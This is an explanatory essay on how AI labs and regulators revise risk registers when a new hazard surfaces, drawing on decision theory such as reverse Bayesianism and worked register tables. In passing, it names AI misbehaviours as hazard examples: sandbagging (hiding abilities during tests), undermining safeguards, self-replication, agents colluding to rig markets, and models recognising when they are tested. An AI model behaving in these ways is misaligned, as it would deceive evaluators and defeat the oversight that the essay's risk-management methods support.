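# How regulators and AI labs should decide when a new kind of hazard is discovered

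## What it means for a hazard to be missing from the list

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the governments that regulate them, manage danger largely with lists. A developer names the harms that worry it, such as help with biological weapons or automated hacking, tests each new model for them, and promises certain safeguards if the results are bad. Regulators write the risks that a company must assess into a law or code. When a new model turns out to be dangerous in a way that isn't on the list, nobody has tested for the hazard or decided how much of it is tolerable, and the existing promises cover other hazards. Staff at the company or the agency then have to decide how worried to be, whether to pull the model, and whether the old promises still make sense.

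Decision theorists, who study how a rational person should choose under uncertainty, treat a hazard missing from the list as a case of unawareness, which means not having considered a possibility at all, rather than thinking it unlikely. Awareness growth happens when a decision-maker starts to consider a possibility they had not considered before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes unawareness as a challenge to every existing theory of how people ought to choose. The standard theory, for example, starts from a fixed set of possible states of the world and possible outcomes, but the decision-maker may be unaware of some of both.

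### The documents

The simplest of the relevant documents is the risk register, an organisation's list of hazards. It records each hazard's estimated likelihood and severity, its owner and the planned response. Each entry covers a hazard category, meaning a type of harm or a way harm can happen.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul where developers committed to doing so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, compares all twelve. Nine of the companies monitor two to four of the familiar hazard categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

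A framework works by setting thresholds and making promises. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for stated safeguards once a model reaches it. Meta identifies the relevant abilities by working backwards from outcomes. One such outcome is the end-to-end automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and Meta gives examples of the abilities a model would need to cause it.

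In an if-then commitment, a company states in advance what measure it will take if a model reaches the threshold. Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal form with two measurable indicators, one for the risk and one for the safeguard. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the safeguard indicator has to reach a threshold of its own, and the company should stop developing or deploying the model until it does. Actual commitments are looser, and most companies use wording such as "may consider" for steps as large as a pause. They still carry some legal weight. California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

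An if-then commitment needs a condition, and a company cannot write one for an ability nobody has thought of. A new hazard therefore triggers no commitment. How serious this failing is depends on why the hazard was missing from the list.

### Unlikely, ruled out, left off, never thought of

Sometimes people have thought of a hazard and judged it unlikely. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, describes a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and is considering releasing a moth that may eat it. Her credence (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability) is 0.75 that the moth will eat the cactus and 0.25 that it won't. She can therefore account for the chance of failure when she compares releasing the moth with uprooting the plants by hand.

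If she were instead certain that the moth would eat the cactus, she would assign failure a probability of exactly zero. She would have considered failure and ruled it out, which is a much stronger and riskier attitude than thinking it improbable.

A hazard can also be missing from the document even though the developer considered it. The developer Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, along with the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because it considers studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Even if that is a poor reason, it shows that Cohere considered these risks. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as that it be plausible, measurable and severe, but don't explain how the excluded risks fail them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies give no reason for leaving out manipulation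 or particular forms of loss of control. Without a stated reason, an outsider cannot tell whether a company considered the hazard and rejected it or never considered it.

A hazard can also be missing because nobody has thought of it. The conservationist knows what moths and pests are, but she has not considered that the moth, once released, might eat native plants and become a pest itself. Steele and Stefánsson compare her with decision-makers whose unawareness was deeper. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, imported coal was a possible alternative, but the country's contribution to climate change played no part in the decision. The decision-makers arguably chose well, but they lacked one of the best reasons for their choice. Scientists had discovered the possibility of a man-made greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but it became widely known only in the 1970s.

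Steele and Stefánsson deliberately put the two cases in one class, though they look very different. They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This is a demanding standard for a company. If a researcher has described a hazard in a paper, but the people who approve a release do not have that hazard in front of them, they are unaware of it.

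Being certain that something will not happen is easy to confuse with never having thought of it, because people take no precautions in either case. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) offers a simple way to tell them apart by asking, "Have you considered that this could happen?" The question contains no evidence, so it should not change the mind of someone who was already certain that the event would not happen, but someone who had never thought of the possibility may have to reassess a good deal.

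Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, uses choices between bets to distinguish being unaware of a possibility from being certain it won't happen. A conservationist who is certain that the moth will not become a pest places no value on a prize payable if it does, and values a prize payable if it does not as much as the same amount in cash. For someone who has never thought of moths as pests, changing either prize makes no difference. Because offering someone a bet can itself give them the idea, as Schipper concedes, the test works better as a definition than as a procedure.

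### What ordinary updating can and cannot do

Bayesian theory, the standard account of rational degrees of belief, has a rule for learning called conditionalization. On learning that A is true, and nothing more, a person should set her credence in any proposition B to the credence she previously had in B on the supposition of A:

P_new(B) = P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than zero.

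The conservationist thinks a drought is as likely as not. She gives the moth a 0.6 chance of eating the cactus in a drought and a 0.9 chance otherwise, so her overall credence that it will eat the cactus is 0.75. When she learns that a drought is coming, she rules out the possibilities without one. The two that remain are drought with the moth eating the cactus (0.3) and drought with the moth failing to (0.2). She scales these up until they sum to one, which raises her credence in failure from 0.25 to 0.4. An organisation should treat a hazard that it has considered and thinks unlikely in the same way, using the rule to determine how much new evidence changes its credence.

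Conditionalization cannot add the possibility that the moth is a pest to the conservationist's model. Her probabilities sum to one across the possibilities she has listed, and conditionalization only removes some of those and redistributes their probability among the rest. The pest possibility isn't listed, so it has no assigned probability, not even a low one. If a bystander later adds it with a probability of zero, it stays at zero whatever the conservationist observes, because the numerator, P(A & pest), is zero for any observation A. But if she observes moths stripping the native shrubs, and that observation also had a probability of zero, the rule gives no answer because it would require dividing by zero.

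The same division by zero arises for a person who had considered a hazard and ruled it out. Steele and Stefánsson note that Bayesians typically assume that nobody ever learns something to which they had given zero probability, and they leave open what a person should do if it happens. People can avoid the problem by never giving zero probability to a hazard they can describe, but they can't take this precaution for a hazard they can't describe. A hazard that staff knew about but left off the list poses no problem for the theory. If they have a credence in it, evidence changes that credence in the usual way, and only the list needs correcting.

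People tend to become aware of a new hazard at the same time as they get evidence that it is real. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020), a formal study of how beliefs change as awareness grows, treats this as two updates, first becoming aware of the possibility and then learning that it is true. Conditionalization handles the second update, but theorists have had to propose new rules for the first. The best known, reverse Bayesianism, requires the ratios between old probabilities to stay the same as awareness grows.

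A regulator who hears of a new hazard from a company, or from that company's rival, has reason to ask which companies would gain by reporting it. Francetich and Schipper model a similar problem, in which a contractor can alert a buyer to levels of cost that she had not imagined, and she then has to ask which contractors would gain by telling her.

### Refinement and expansion

Awareness can grow by splitting old possibilities or by adding new ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to see tonight's foreign film. She doesn't know which film is showing, but she assumes it will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Then she realises that her French and German are poor, and that her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is. Each possibility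 splits in two, depending on whether the language is difficult. Dividing possibilities already considered into finer ones is called refinement.

Suppose she realizes instead that the film could be a drama. She discovers that thriller and comedy were never the only possible genres. This is called expansion, because a French drama and a German drama are both outside the four original possibilities.

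| State of awareness | Languages | Genres | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | French, German | Thriller, comedy | 4 |
| After refinement | French, German, each at high or low difficulty | Thriller, comedy | 8 |
| After expansion | French, German | Thriller, comedy, drama | 6 |

A refinement need not touch everything (perhaps only French varies in difficulty), and the two kinds of growth can happen together.

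A hazard list can grow when a company divides an existing entry into more specific ones or recognizes a new danger. OpenAI divides the general worry about models acting on their own into long-range autonomy, sandbagging (hiding abilities during tests), self-replication and undermining safeguards. Replacing one broad entry with those four would refine a list. A company that listed only weapons and cyberattacks would expand its list if it came to see manipulating users as a danger too.

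It is not always obvious which of the two has occurred. If "the moth eats the cactus" left open what else the moth might eat, then the thought that it could become a pest divides that possibility into more specific ones, and the growth is refinement. If the conservationist had assumed the moth was otherwise harmless, the same thought adds a possibility outside those she had considered. Steele and Stefánsson allow both readings. The ambiguity matters for broad headings such as "misuse" or "loss of control", because a company can nearly always claim afterwards that one of them already covered the surprise.

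Some lists end with a catch-all entry meaning "something not listed here", to which the list's owner may assign a probability. Adding any new hazard to such a list formally counts as refining the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson leave the catch-all out of their general model, partly because it is hard to see how anyone could grasp all the other ways the world might be. They do accept a more modest version for a person who suspects she has left something out.

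The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the suspicion that there are things one has not thought of "awareness of unawareness". Any sensible regulator has this suspicion, but it is little help in deciding what to do. Officials have to justify what they do, as Francetich and Schipper observe, and legislators do not like unspecific requests for money. So officials can take into account only events they have thought of or that somebody has pointed out to them.

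### Three questions to ask of each case

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish between whether a hazard is unfamiliar and whether anybody had planned to learn about it, and this distinction applies well to AI developers. A laboratory that runs scheduled hacking tests plans to learn about a familiar hazard. A customer's report of a hacking incident is unplanned, but the hazard is still familiar. Open-ended testing, in which people probe a model with no particular harm in mind, is a plan to discover unfamiliar hazards, and most frameworks contain no process of that kind. In the fourth case, an unlisted hazard surfaces during ordinary use, when nobody was looking for it.

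When a hazard turns out to be missing from the list, the people responsible have to judge how likely it is and whether its discovery should change their estimates for the hazards already listed. They also have to decide what to do immediately, often before they have worked out those estimates. A company that can't yet estimate the likelihood of a new hazard can still reasonably suspend a model because of it, or leave the model running if the harm would be slight and easy to reverse.

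A company that promised to release a model once it had passed certain weapons and hacking tests may find that the model passes them but is dangerous in a way they don't cover. The company can keep the promise as written, add a condition, or rewrite the whole policy. Anyone who relied on the original wording will want to know which it chose and why.

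## A risk register gains a row: the rule of reverse Bayesianism

A hypothetical developer keeps a risk register of what might cause the first severe incident involving its models next year. Its staff have thought of three causes. They give biological misuse a credence of 0.02, a cyberattack 0.06 and runaway automated research 0.02, which leaves 0.90 for a year with no severe incident. These four credences sum to one, so none is left for a cause the staff haven't thought of.

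Then a researcher points out that AI agents working for different customers might collude, for example to rig a market. Nobody on the staff had considered this, and they settle on a credence of 0.02. The register now sums to 1.02, so the staff have to bring it back to 1. They could take the whole 0.02 out of "no incident", or they could discard the old numbers and estimate everything afresh. If they follow reverse Bayesianism, they multiply each of the four old entries by 0.98, which restores the total to 1 and keeps the old entries in the same proportions to one another.

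| Cause of the first severe incident | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.02 | 0.0196 |
| Cyberattack | 0.06 | 0.0588 |
| Runaway automated research | 0.02 | 0.0196 |
| Collusion between agents | not considered | 0.02 |
| No severe incident | 0.90 | 0.882 |
| Total risk of a severe incident | 0.10 | 0.118 |

A cyberattack is still three times as likely as biological misuse after the discovery. The total risk rises by 0.018 rather than 0.02, because a tenth of the new row's probability comes from the three old causes and the rest from "no incident". The probability for biological misuse drops from 0.02 to 0.0196 because each row covers only the first incident, and the staff now allow for years in which collusion causes it. The drop is not evidence that biological misuse has become less of a danger.

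### Acts, consequences and states

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013) derived the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* from assumptions about how people choose. They start with two short lists, the acts a person could take and the consequences she thinks might follow, rather than with the standard theory's fixed set of states. A state then specifies what every available act would lead to, so a person who knew the true state would have no uncertainty left.

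Take a developer that can either publish a model's weights, so that anyone can run it, or host the model on its own servers. It has two consequences in view, no harm and a cyberattack. Two acts with two possible consequences each make four states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | no harm | no harm | attack | attack |
| Host the model | no harm | attack | no harm | attack |

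If the developer discovers a third consequence, such as collusion, each act has three possible results and there are nine states. The original four remain, and in each of the five new ones at least one act leads to collusion. Adding states in this way is called expansion. Karni and Vierø's example is Columbus, who presumably allowed for drowning, turning back and reaching India, but could not have allowed for an unknown continent.

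A new act changes the states differently. Suppose the developer realises that it could release the model to a few vetted customers. With three acts and two consequences, there are now eight states, because each of the original four splits in two depending on whether the vetted release would lead to an attack. This splitting is called refinement. When Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in 1942, he added a new way of producing electricity and explosions, which were both already familiar.

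The developer may also have both lists right but be wrong about what leads to what. If it was certain that hosting a model could never lead to an attack, it gave states 2 and 4 a probability of zero. Karni and Vierø call such states null. Discovering that hosting can lead to attacks adds no row or column to the table, but the developer must now give the two null states a probability above zero. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not connect them.

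The doctors had probably never considered the connection, but the model represents them as having ruled it out. For links, Karni and Vierø deliberately treat never considering and ruling out as the same, because they infer beliefs from choices. A person who is sure that bowls of water are harmless makes the same choices as one who has never wondered about them.

### From stable preferences to stable ratios

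Karni and Vierø assume that at any level of awareness a person chooses as expected-utility theory prescribes. She can rank all her options consistently, and no option is infinitely better or worse than another. Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, never reverses her ranking of them. A better prize in a state she thinks possible always improves an option, and she isn't indifferent between everything. These standard axioms are enough to give her one set of probabilities before the discovery and another after it, but they don't connect the two sets.

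Further axioms do that. Under invariant risk preferences, the discovery does not change how she ranks lotteries with known odds over the old consequences. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020), a later generalization, drops this axiom because Dominiak and Tserenjigmid had shown it to be redundant. The main axiom, awareness consistency, applies to two options that have the same result as each other in every newly discovered state, and so differ only in the old ones. It requires her to rank them as she did before the discovery. Discovering new acts splits the old states into groups of finer states, and a matching axiom, projection consistency, covers those groups.

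Two lottery tickets show how a condition on preferences fixes the ratio between probabilities. One ticket gives a 30% chance of a prize if biological misuse causes the first severe incident. The other gives a 10% chance of the same prize if a cyberattack does. Under the original register, the chance of winning is 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 with the first ticket and 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006 with the second, so the head of risk is indifferent between them. She then learns about collusion. Neither ticket can win if collusion comes first, so awareness consistency requires her to remain indifferent. Therefore 0.30 times her new credence in biological misuse must equal 0.10 times her new credence in a cyberattack, so the ratio between the two credences is still one to three. The same reasoning applies to any two rows of the original register.

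Karni and Vierø's theorem is the general version. A person satisfies the axioms if and only if she maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, values the old consequences as she did before, and has credences that obey

P(A)/P(B) = P+(A)/P+(B)

for any old possibilities A and B that she had not ruled out, where P is her credence before the discovery and P+ her credence after it. It follows that her old credence in A equals her new credence in A on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is the true one. In the register, 0.0588 / 0.98 gives back 0.06. Reverse Bayesianism is conditionalization run backwards.

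The formula also covers null states, those she had given zero probability, for which conditionalization is undefined. When she comes to consider some of them possible, every state she already thought possible loses the same fraction of its probability to them, just as it would to brand-new states.

When awareness grows by refinement, A on the right-hand side stands for the whole group of finer states into which A has split. Together, these groups still cover every possibility, so the old probabilities don't shrink. The effect of adding a hazard therefore depends on how a company lays out its register. Many registers have a separate yes-or-no question for each hazard, such as whether there will be a severe cyberattack next year or a severe case of biological misuse. Adding a question about collusion to such a register splits every old possibility in two, but under the rule the probabilities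 of the old answers don't change. The old entries fell in the table above only because its rows were competing answers to a single question.

### How much the new row should get

The rule did not set the 0.02 for collusion. The staff could have chosen 0.30, multiplied the old entries by 0.70, and still followed the rule. If the new row gets a probability of x, the total risk becomes 0.10 + 0.90x, which is 0.118 when x is 0.02 and 0.37 when x is 0.30. A decision about whether to pull the model could easily depend on that difference.

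Karni and Vierø acknowledge that this "may appear as a serious limitation", and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap. It gives a rule for revising a person's starting probabilities, but not for choosing them. In Leonard Savage's classical theory, a person's choices between bets reveal her starting probabilities, and her choices after a discovery can reveal the probability she gives the new row in the same way. This seems a fair defence of their theory, but it doesn't help the staff much. They have no settled preferences between bets on agent collusion, and they wanted a number partly to help them form some.

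When a decision involves several acts, a discovery usually creates several new states at once, and the rule does not determine how to divide probability among those either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) proposes settling the division with an extra assumption, act independence, which means that the outcome of one act is statistically independent of the outcome of any other, as if each act were a separate slot machine.

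Suppose the developer learns that publishing the weights has a 0.10 chance of leading to collusion and that hosting the model has a 0.05 chance. If the acts are independent, the chance that both would lead to collusion is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The chance that only publishing would is 0.095, and the chance that only hosting would is 0.045. The four old states share the remaining 0.855 in their old proportions. The developer divides the 0.095 between the possibility that hosting would lead to an attack and the possibility that it would do no harm, in the proportions it used before. All nine states now have definite probabilities.

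Chakravarty and colleagues say that the independence assumption often fails. Whether fracking for gas would contaminate groundwater probably has little to do with whether imported liquefied gas would catch fire. But the risk of catching HIV from a shared needle and the risk of catching it from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. Two ways of releasing the same model seem much closer to the second case. If the model would collude under either kind of release in every situation where hosting it led to collusion, the chance that both acts would lead to collusion would be 0.05, ten times the figure under independence, and the old states would keep a combined probability of 0.90. Without independence, the developer has to know how the new possibilities correlate with one another and with the old ones.

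Even with independence, the decision-maker needs a source for the 0.10 and the 0.05. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the decision-maker learns them in making the discovery. That is plausible for a disease whose cases doctors have already counted, but rather optimistic for a hazard that somebody raised in a meeting last week. The assumption also cannot help with the original register, which concerns a single course of action and gained a single new possibility.

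### Discoveries that arrive with evidence

The 2013 theorem for new consequences assumes that everything the person thought possible before a discovery remains possible after it. Karni and colleagues relax this assumption in their generalization. Their example is an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. Without the drug he is sure to be fit next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of being fit next month, and otherwise he'll be fit next year. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive and that he would need rehabilitation if he took it. This discovery rules out competing next month and adds the possibility that he would never compete again.

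The generalized rule preserves ratios only among the original possibilities that have not been ruled out. Suppose the developer's staff learn that collusion is possible and, in the same investigation, establish that runaway automated research cannot happen with their current systems. They delete the row for runaway research and give its 0.02 to collusion. Biological misuse, cyberattack and "no incident" stay at 0.02, 0.06 and 0.90, so their ratios are unchanged. For the athlete, only one original possibility remains, the one in which he is fit next year whatever he does. He therefore has no ratio to preserve, and his new credences only have to sum to one.

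He could also have learned first that the drug might end his career and only later that it rules out competing next month. Karni and colleagues point out that he could end up with the same beliefs either way. But if he has to decide before learning the second fact, he may take the drug for a benefit it cannot deliver. A company is in the same position if it decides on a release after hearing of a new hazard but before working out which of its old assumptions the hazard overturns.

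This generalization lets a discovery eliminate an old possibility but not make it somewhat less likely. Karni and colleagues justify the restriction by saying that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support it, never prove it. Most evidence about AI hazards is less clear-cut. A failed test makes a cyberattack more likely without proving that one will happen, and the staff would want to account for that.

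Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) offers a rule, which he calls extended Bayesianism, for cases in which a person becomes aware of new possibilities and receives evidence at the same time. She first divides the probability of each old possibility among the finer possibilities she can now see within it, keeping the total for each old one unchanged. Then she conditionalizes on the evidence in the usual way.

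In his example, a patient has disease A with probability 1/2, disease B with probability 1/4 or disease C with probability 1/4. His doctor calls to say that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests have ruled out C2. The patient could not have planned for this evidence, because he had never heard of the variants. Suppose he divides C's probability equally, giving each variant 1/8. Removing C2 leaves a total of 7/8, and dividing by that total gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. C has fallen from 1/4 to 1/7, but A is still twice as likely as B because the news was about neither.

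The patient chose the equal division himself. If he had given C2 three-quarters of C's probability, he would have ended with 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. Piermont shows that under every permissible division, the ratio between two old possibilities can change only if the evidence rules out part of at least one of them. If the other is left intact, its probability must not fall relative to the first. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which there is no evidence to conditionalize on. Piermont notes that by the time anyone asks a person for her new beliefs, she may well have taken in some evidence too, so a change in the ratios does not prove that she broke the rule.

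His rule can also end up constraining almost nothing. Imagine the developer's staff discover that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, a possibility they had never considered, and then learn that theirs can. Each row of the register now divides into a part where the model recognises tests and a part where it doesn't, and the evidence rules out the second part of every row. Because nobody had a credence in any of these parts before, the staff may divide each row's probability between them however they like, and the ratios between the rows can end up at almost any value. The only remaining constraint is that whatever had zero probability keeps it. Piermont calls learning of this kind a paradigm shift and thinks the theory is right to constrain beliefs so little here, since the evidence bears no fixed relation to anything the person had thought about before.

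### The case for leaving the ratios alone

Karni and Vierø's own argument for the rule is that an unforeseen event shows the old picture of the world to be incomplete but does not make it worthless. The staff's reasons for thinking a cyberattack three times as likely as biological misuse concerned hackers and pathogens, and a story about agents rigging a market does not obviously weaken them.

The same goes for choices. Suppose the company can afford either stricter filters on biology questions or better monitoring for hacking, and neither would do anything about collusion. If it preferred the monitoring last week, it would be odd for the news about collusion to make it prefer the filters. A requirement called awareness consistency rules out that switch. The company may still spend the money on something else, because the requirement applies only to comparisons between options that do equally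 well or badly against the new hazard.

False alarms give another reason to use reverse Bayesianism. If the staff later establish that collusion is impossible, they delete the row and conditionalize, and under reverse Bayesianism every old entry returns to its original value. If they had instead taken the whole 0.02 from "no incident", the cyberattack row would have stayed at 0.06, and deleting collusion would have raised it to about 0.061. The company would then overestimate the risk of a cyberattack because it had once considered a hazard that doesn't exist. This error grows with the probability first given to collusion. If the staff had given it 0.30, the cyberattack row would have ended at about 0.086.

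The rule also saves work, because a company with fifty rows in its register need not reassess all of them whenever somebody thinks of a fifty-first. If one of the old ratios does change, an auditor can ask for the evidence behind the change, which makes it harder to mark down an inconvenient hazard as part of a general revision. The rule assumes that becoming aware of the new hazard is not itself a reason to reconsider the old ones, and critics have constructed cases in which it is.

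### Testing the rule with urns

People may not revise their beliefs in this way, even if they should. They often break the ordinary Bayesian rule, and hindsight tends to distort their memory of what they used to believe. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) reports two laboratory experiments that tested whether people follow the reverse Bayesian rule.

The first had 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. They watched 20 draws from a real urn containing 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 tokens and 36 marked with a prize of 190. They then estimated the probability of each prize, and the experimenters paid them in a way that rewarded honest estimates. Next, the experimenters brought out a second urn, showed one ball marked with a new prize, and tipped the urn's 15 balls into the first. The new prize was low (15 tokens) for some groups and high (375) for others.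 The participants estimated the probabilities again. They did not know how many balls either urn had held, so they had to guess the size of the new entry, much as the developer's staff did.

An ideal test would have assured participants that there would be no surprises and then let a surprise affect their payment, but that would have meant deceiving them. Becker and colleagues therefore tested each feature in a separate group. One group heard that the urn held "two and only two prizes", and the draw that settled their bets on the original urn took place before its contents changed. The other group knew from the start that new balls might be added, and the change immediately affected their payment.

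The correct ratio between the two old prizes was 24 to 36, or about 0.67, both before and after the change. The table gives the average shift in each group's ratio. A Bayes factor measures how much better the data fit "no change" than "some change", and the experimenters counted anything above 3 as strong evidence for no change.

| Group | Participants compared | Average change in ratio | Kept the ratio exactly | Bayes factor |
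|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned, low prize | 75 | 0.007 | 23 | 14.76 |
| Not warned, high prize | 75 | 0.039 | 12 | 6.57 |
| Warned, low prize | 93 | 0.016 | 23 | 9.72 |
| Warned, high prize | 100 | 0.007 | 10 | 16.35 |

On average, participants lowered their estimates for the old prizes by between 7 and 14 percentage points, roughly in proportion, so they had not simply repeated their old answers. Scores on a reasoning test made no significant difference. The finding describes averages, and only 68 of the 343 people in the table kept their ratio exactly, while the rest moved it a little in one direction or the other. In the warned group with the high prize, 61 people moved it one way and 29 the other. A standard test rejected the rule for that group, though the shifts were very small.

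Hardly anyone held back probability for prizes they had not seen, even when warned that new balls might arrive. Before the second urn appeared, 182 of the 193 people who had been warned gave estimates for the two known prizes that summed to 100%.

The second experiment, at the University of Warwick, had 174 participants instead of the planned 300 because of the pandemic. Each person drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns without knowing which colours they contained. After every draw, they estimated the number of marbles of each colour seen so far and the total number of all unseen colours. When a new colour turned up, the ratios between the old ones again showed no significant change after correction for the number of tests. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. The Bayes factor fell below 3 in two of the nine comparisons, and Becker and colleagues (2023), in slides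 on the same experiments, acknowledge that many people left their old estimates untouched, possibly because a button on the screen let them fill in their previous answers.

In the second experiment, people did allow for the unknown. About a third still expected an unseen colour after the last draw. The form had a box for colours not yet seen, and people put numbers in it. That may explain the difference, but the two experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

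In both experiments, participants had good reason to think the old contents of the urn were unchanged, which is when keeping the ratios is most obviously right. The results are therefore evidence that people follow the rule where it plainly applies, but they don't show what people do when a surprise casts doubt on what they knew before. The journal version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds a setting in which the old regime might have changed. There, participants eventually abandoned their model of the old world for a completely different one.

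## When the new row should change the old ones: the critics

In the urn experiments, a ball marked 80 was the same thing before and after the new balls went in. But in a hazard register, a word like "cyberattack" may cover more after a discovery than the people who wrote it had in mind, and somebody then has to decide which of the old numbers reverse Bayesianism protects. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two everyday examples in which the right answer depends on that decision.

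### Another tenant and another tails

A guest is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and gives a credence of 0.5 to it being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. Bob is the only tenant she has in mind, so she also gives 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to her that a second tenant may live there.

If she keeps all her old ratios, she can't give the second tenant any probability. She thought "a tenant is singing" as likely as "Bob is singing", and those two stay equal only if the chance of another tenant singing is zero. Limiting the rule to possibilities that exclude each other doesn't help. The landlord and a tenant exclude each other and together cover every case, so each stays at 0.5. The landlord and Bob also exclude each other, so Bob's probability must still equal the landlord's 0.5, which leaves none for the second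 tenant.

She has to give up one of the ratios, sensibly the ratio of landlord to tenant, because thinking of a second tenant doesn't make Bob less likely than the landlord to be singing. If she gives the second tenant 0.2, the landlord and Bob drop to 0.4 each, and her credence that some tenant is singing rises to 0.6.

A man is about to watch the toss of a fair ten-pence coin. He believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so he assigns a probability of 0.5 each to heads, tails and the lion landing face up. He then becomes aware that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If he copied the guest, he would lower heads and the lion to 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 for Stonehenge, and conclude that a fair coin lands tails 60% of the time. He should instead keep heads and tails at 0.5 and take Stonehenge's probability from the lion's.

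| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Second tenant, or Stonehenge | Any tenant, or tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both examples, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | not considered | 0.5 |
| The singer, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The coin, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The examples start from the same numbers, and their possibilities are logically related in the same way. A rule that uses only this information has to treat the examples alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction seems able to save reverse Bayesianism, at least in the general version that the philosopher Richard Bradley defends. Cases like these are ordinary, since people often know of only one way something could happen and later discover others.

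Each discovery both refines the broad possibility (a tenant, tails) and expands a list that contained only the narrow one (Bob, the lion). The rule gives the right answer if the man treats his discovery as refinement and the guest treats hers as expansion, but it doesn't require this. The right treatment seems to depend on where the 0.5 came from. The man's credence in tails rests on the coin being fair, which has nothing to do with the picture on it. The guest reached her credence in "a tenant" by counting the people she knew about.

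### A pause that depends on a definition

The same ambiguity can decide whether a company stops work. In the hypothetical developer's register, as it stood before anyone thought of collusion, "cyberattack" has 0.06. The staff chose that number with attacks led by people in mind, such as criminals using a model as a tool. Now somebody suggests that a model might lead an attack itself, and the staff give that possibility 0.02. The developer has promised to pause development if the total risk of a severe incident next year goes above 0.11.

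| Cause of the first severe incident | Before | Broad category held fixed | Narrow category kept in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0196 |
| Cyberattack led by people | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.0588 |
| Cyberattack led by a model | not considered | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Runaway automated research | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0196 |
| No severe incident | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.882 |
| Total risk of a severe incident | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.118 |

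If the staff treat the discovery like the coin, the 0.06 already covered every kind of cyberattack. They subtract the new entry from it, the total stays at 0.10 and work continues. If they treat it like the singer, the 0.06 covered only attacks led by people. They add model-led attacks to the total, which rises to 0.118, and the developer has to pause. Staff who agree on how likely a model-led attack is may therefore still disagree about the pause.

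The size of the new entry hardly matters. If the old category is narrow and kept in proportion, any new entry above about 0.011 triggers the pause. If the category is broad and held fixed, no new entry triggers it, because the new entry can only take probability from the existing 0.06. A developer that would rather not pause therefore has a reason to say, after the fact, that the old heading always covered model-led attacks.

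How the staff arrived at 0.06 should settle the matter. They may have taken it from a forecast of severe attacks that started from total damage and ignored who or what was in charge. Such a forecast supports the broad category, much as the coin's fairness does. Or they may have listed the hacking groups they knew of and estimated what each might do. In that case the figure concerns people, and the news gives no reason to lower it. A count of past attacks also seems to support the broad category, but it is a poor basis for the estimate if it comes from years when no model could have led an attack. A typical register has no column for this reasoning. Recording where each figure came from, in a sentence written at the time, would make the old heading much harder to reinterpret later.

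Mahtani looks for the answer in people's attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose the guest runs the kitchen tap, the shower falters, and the singer shouts at the landlord that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. A guest on her first visit, in what looks like communal housing, would be mildly surprised, while an old friend of the household who had stayed there many times would be astonished. Both might have started with the same credences about the landlord and Bob, so those credences can't explain the difference. According to Mahtani, the two guests already had different dispositions towards the idea of a second tenant and would, for instance, have bet differently on it if somebody had raised it.

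Perhaps they even had credences in it all along. Ordinary conditionalization could then govern the update whenever evidence, such as an unfamiliar voice, brings the idea to mind. Mahtani only sketches this account, and she leaves open what should happen when a thought arrives without any evidence. But the account suggests that the developer could ask its staff how surprised they would have been last year to hear of a severe attack led by a model. Their answers would be a weak guide to what the 0.06 included, given the effects of hindsight.

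### When the new possibility is evidence about the old ones

In Mahtani's examples, the difficulty is working out which old ratio to keep. Steele and Stefánsson describe discoveries that should change the ratio between two old possibilities even when everyone agrees on what the possibilities are.

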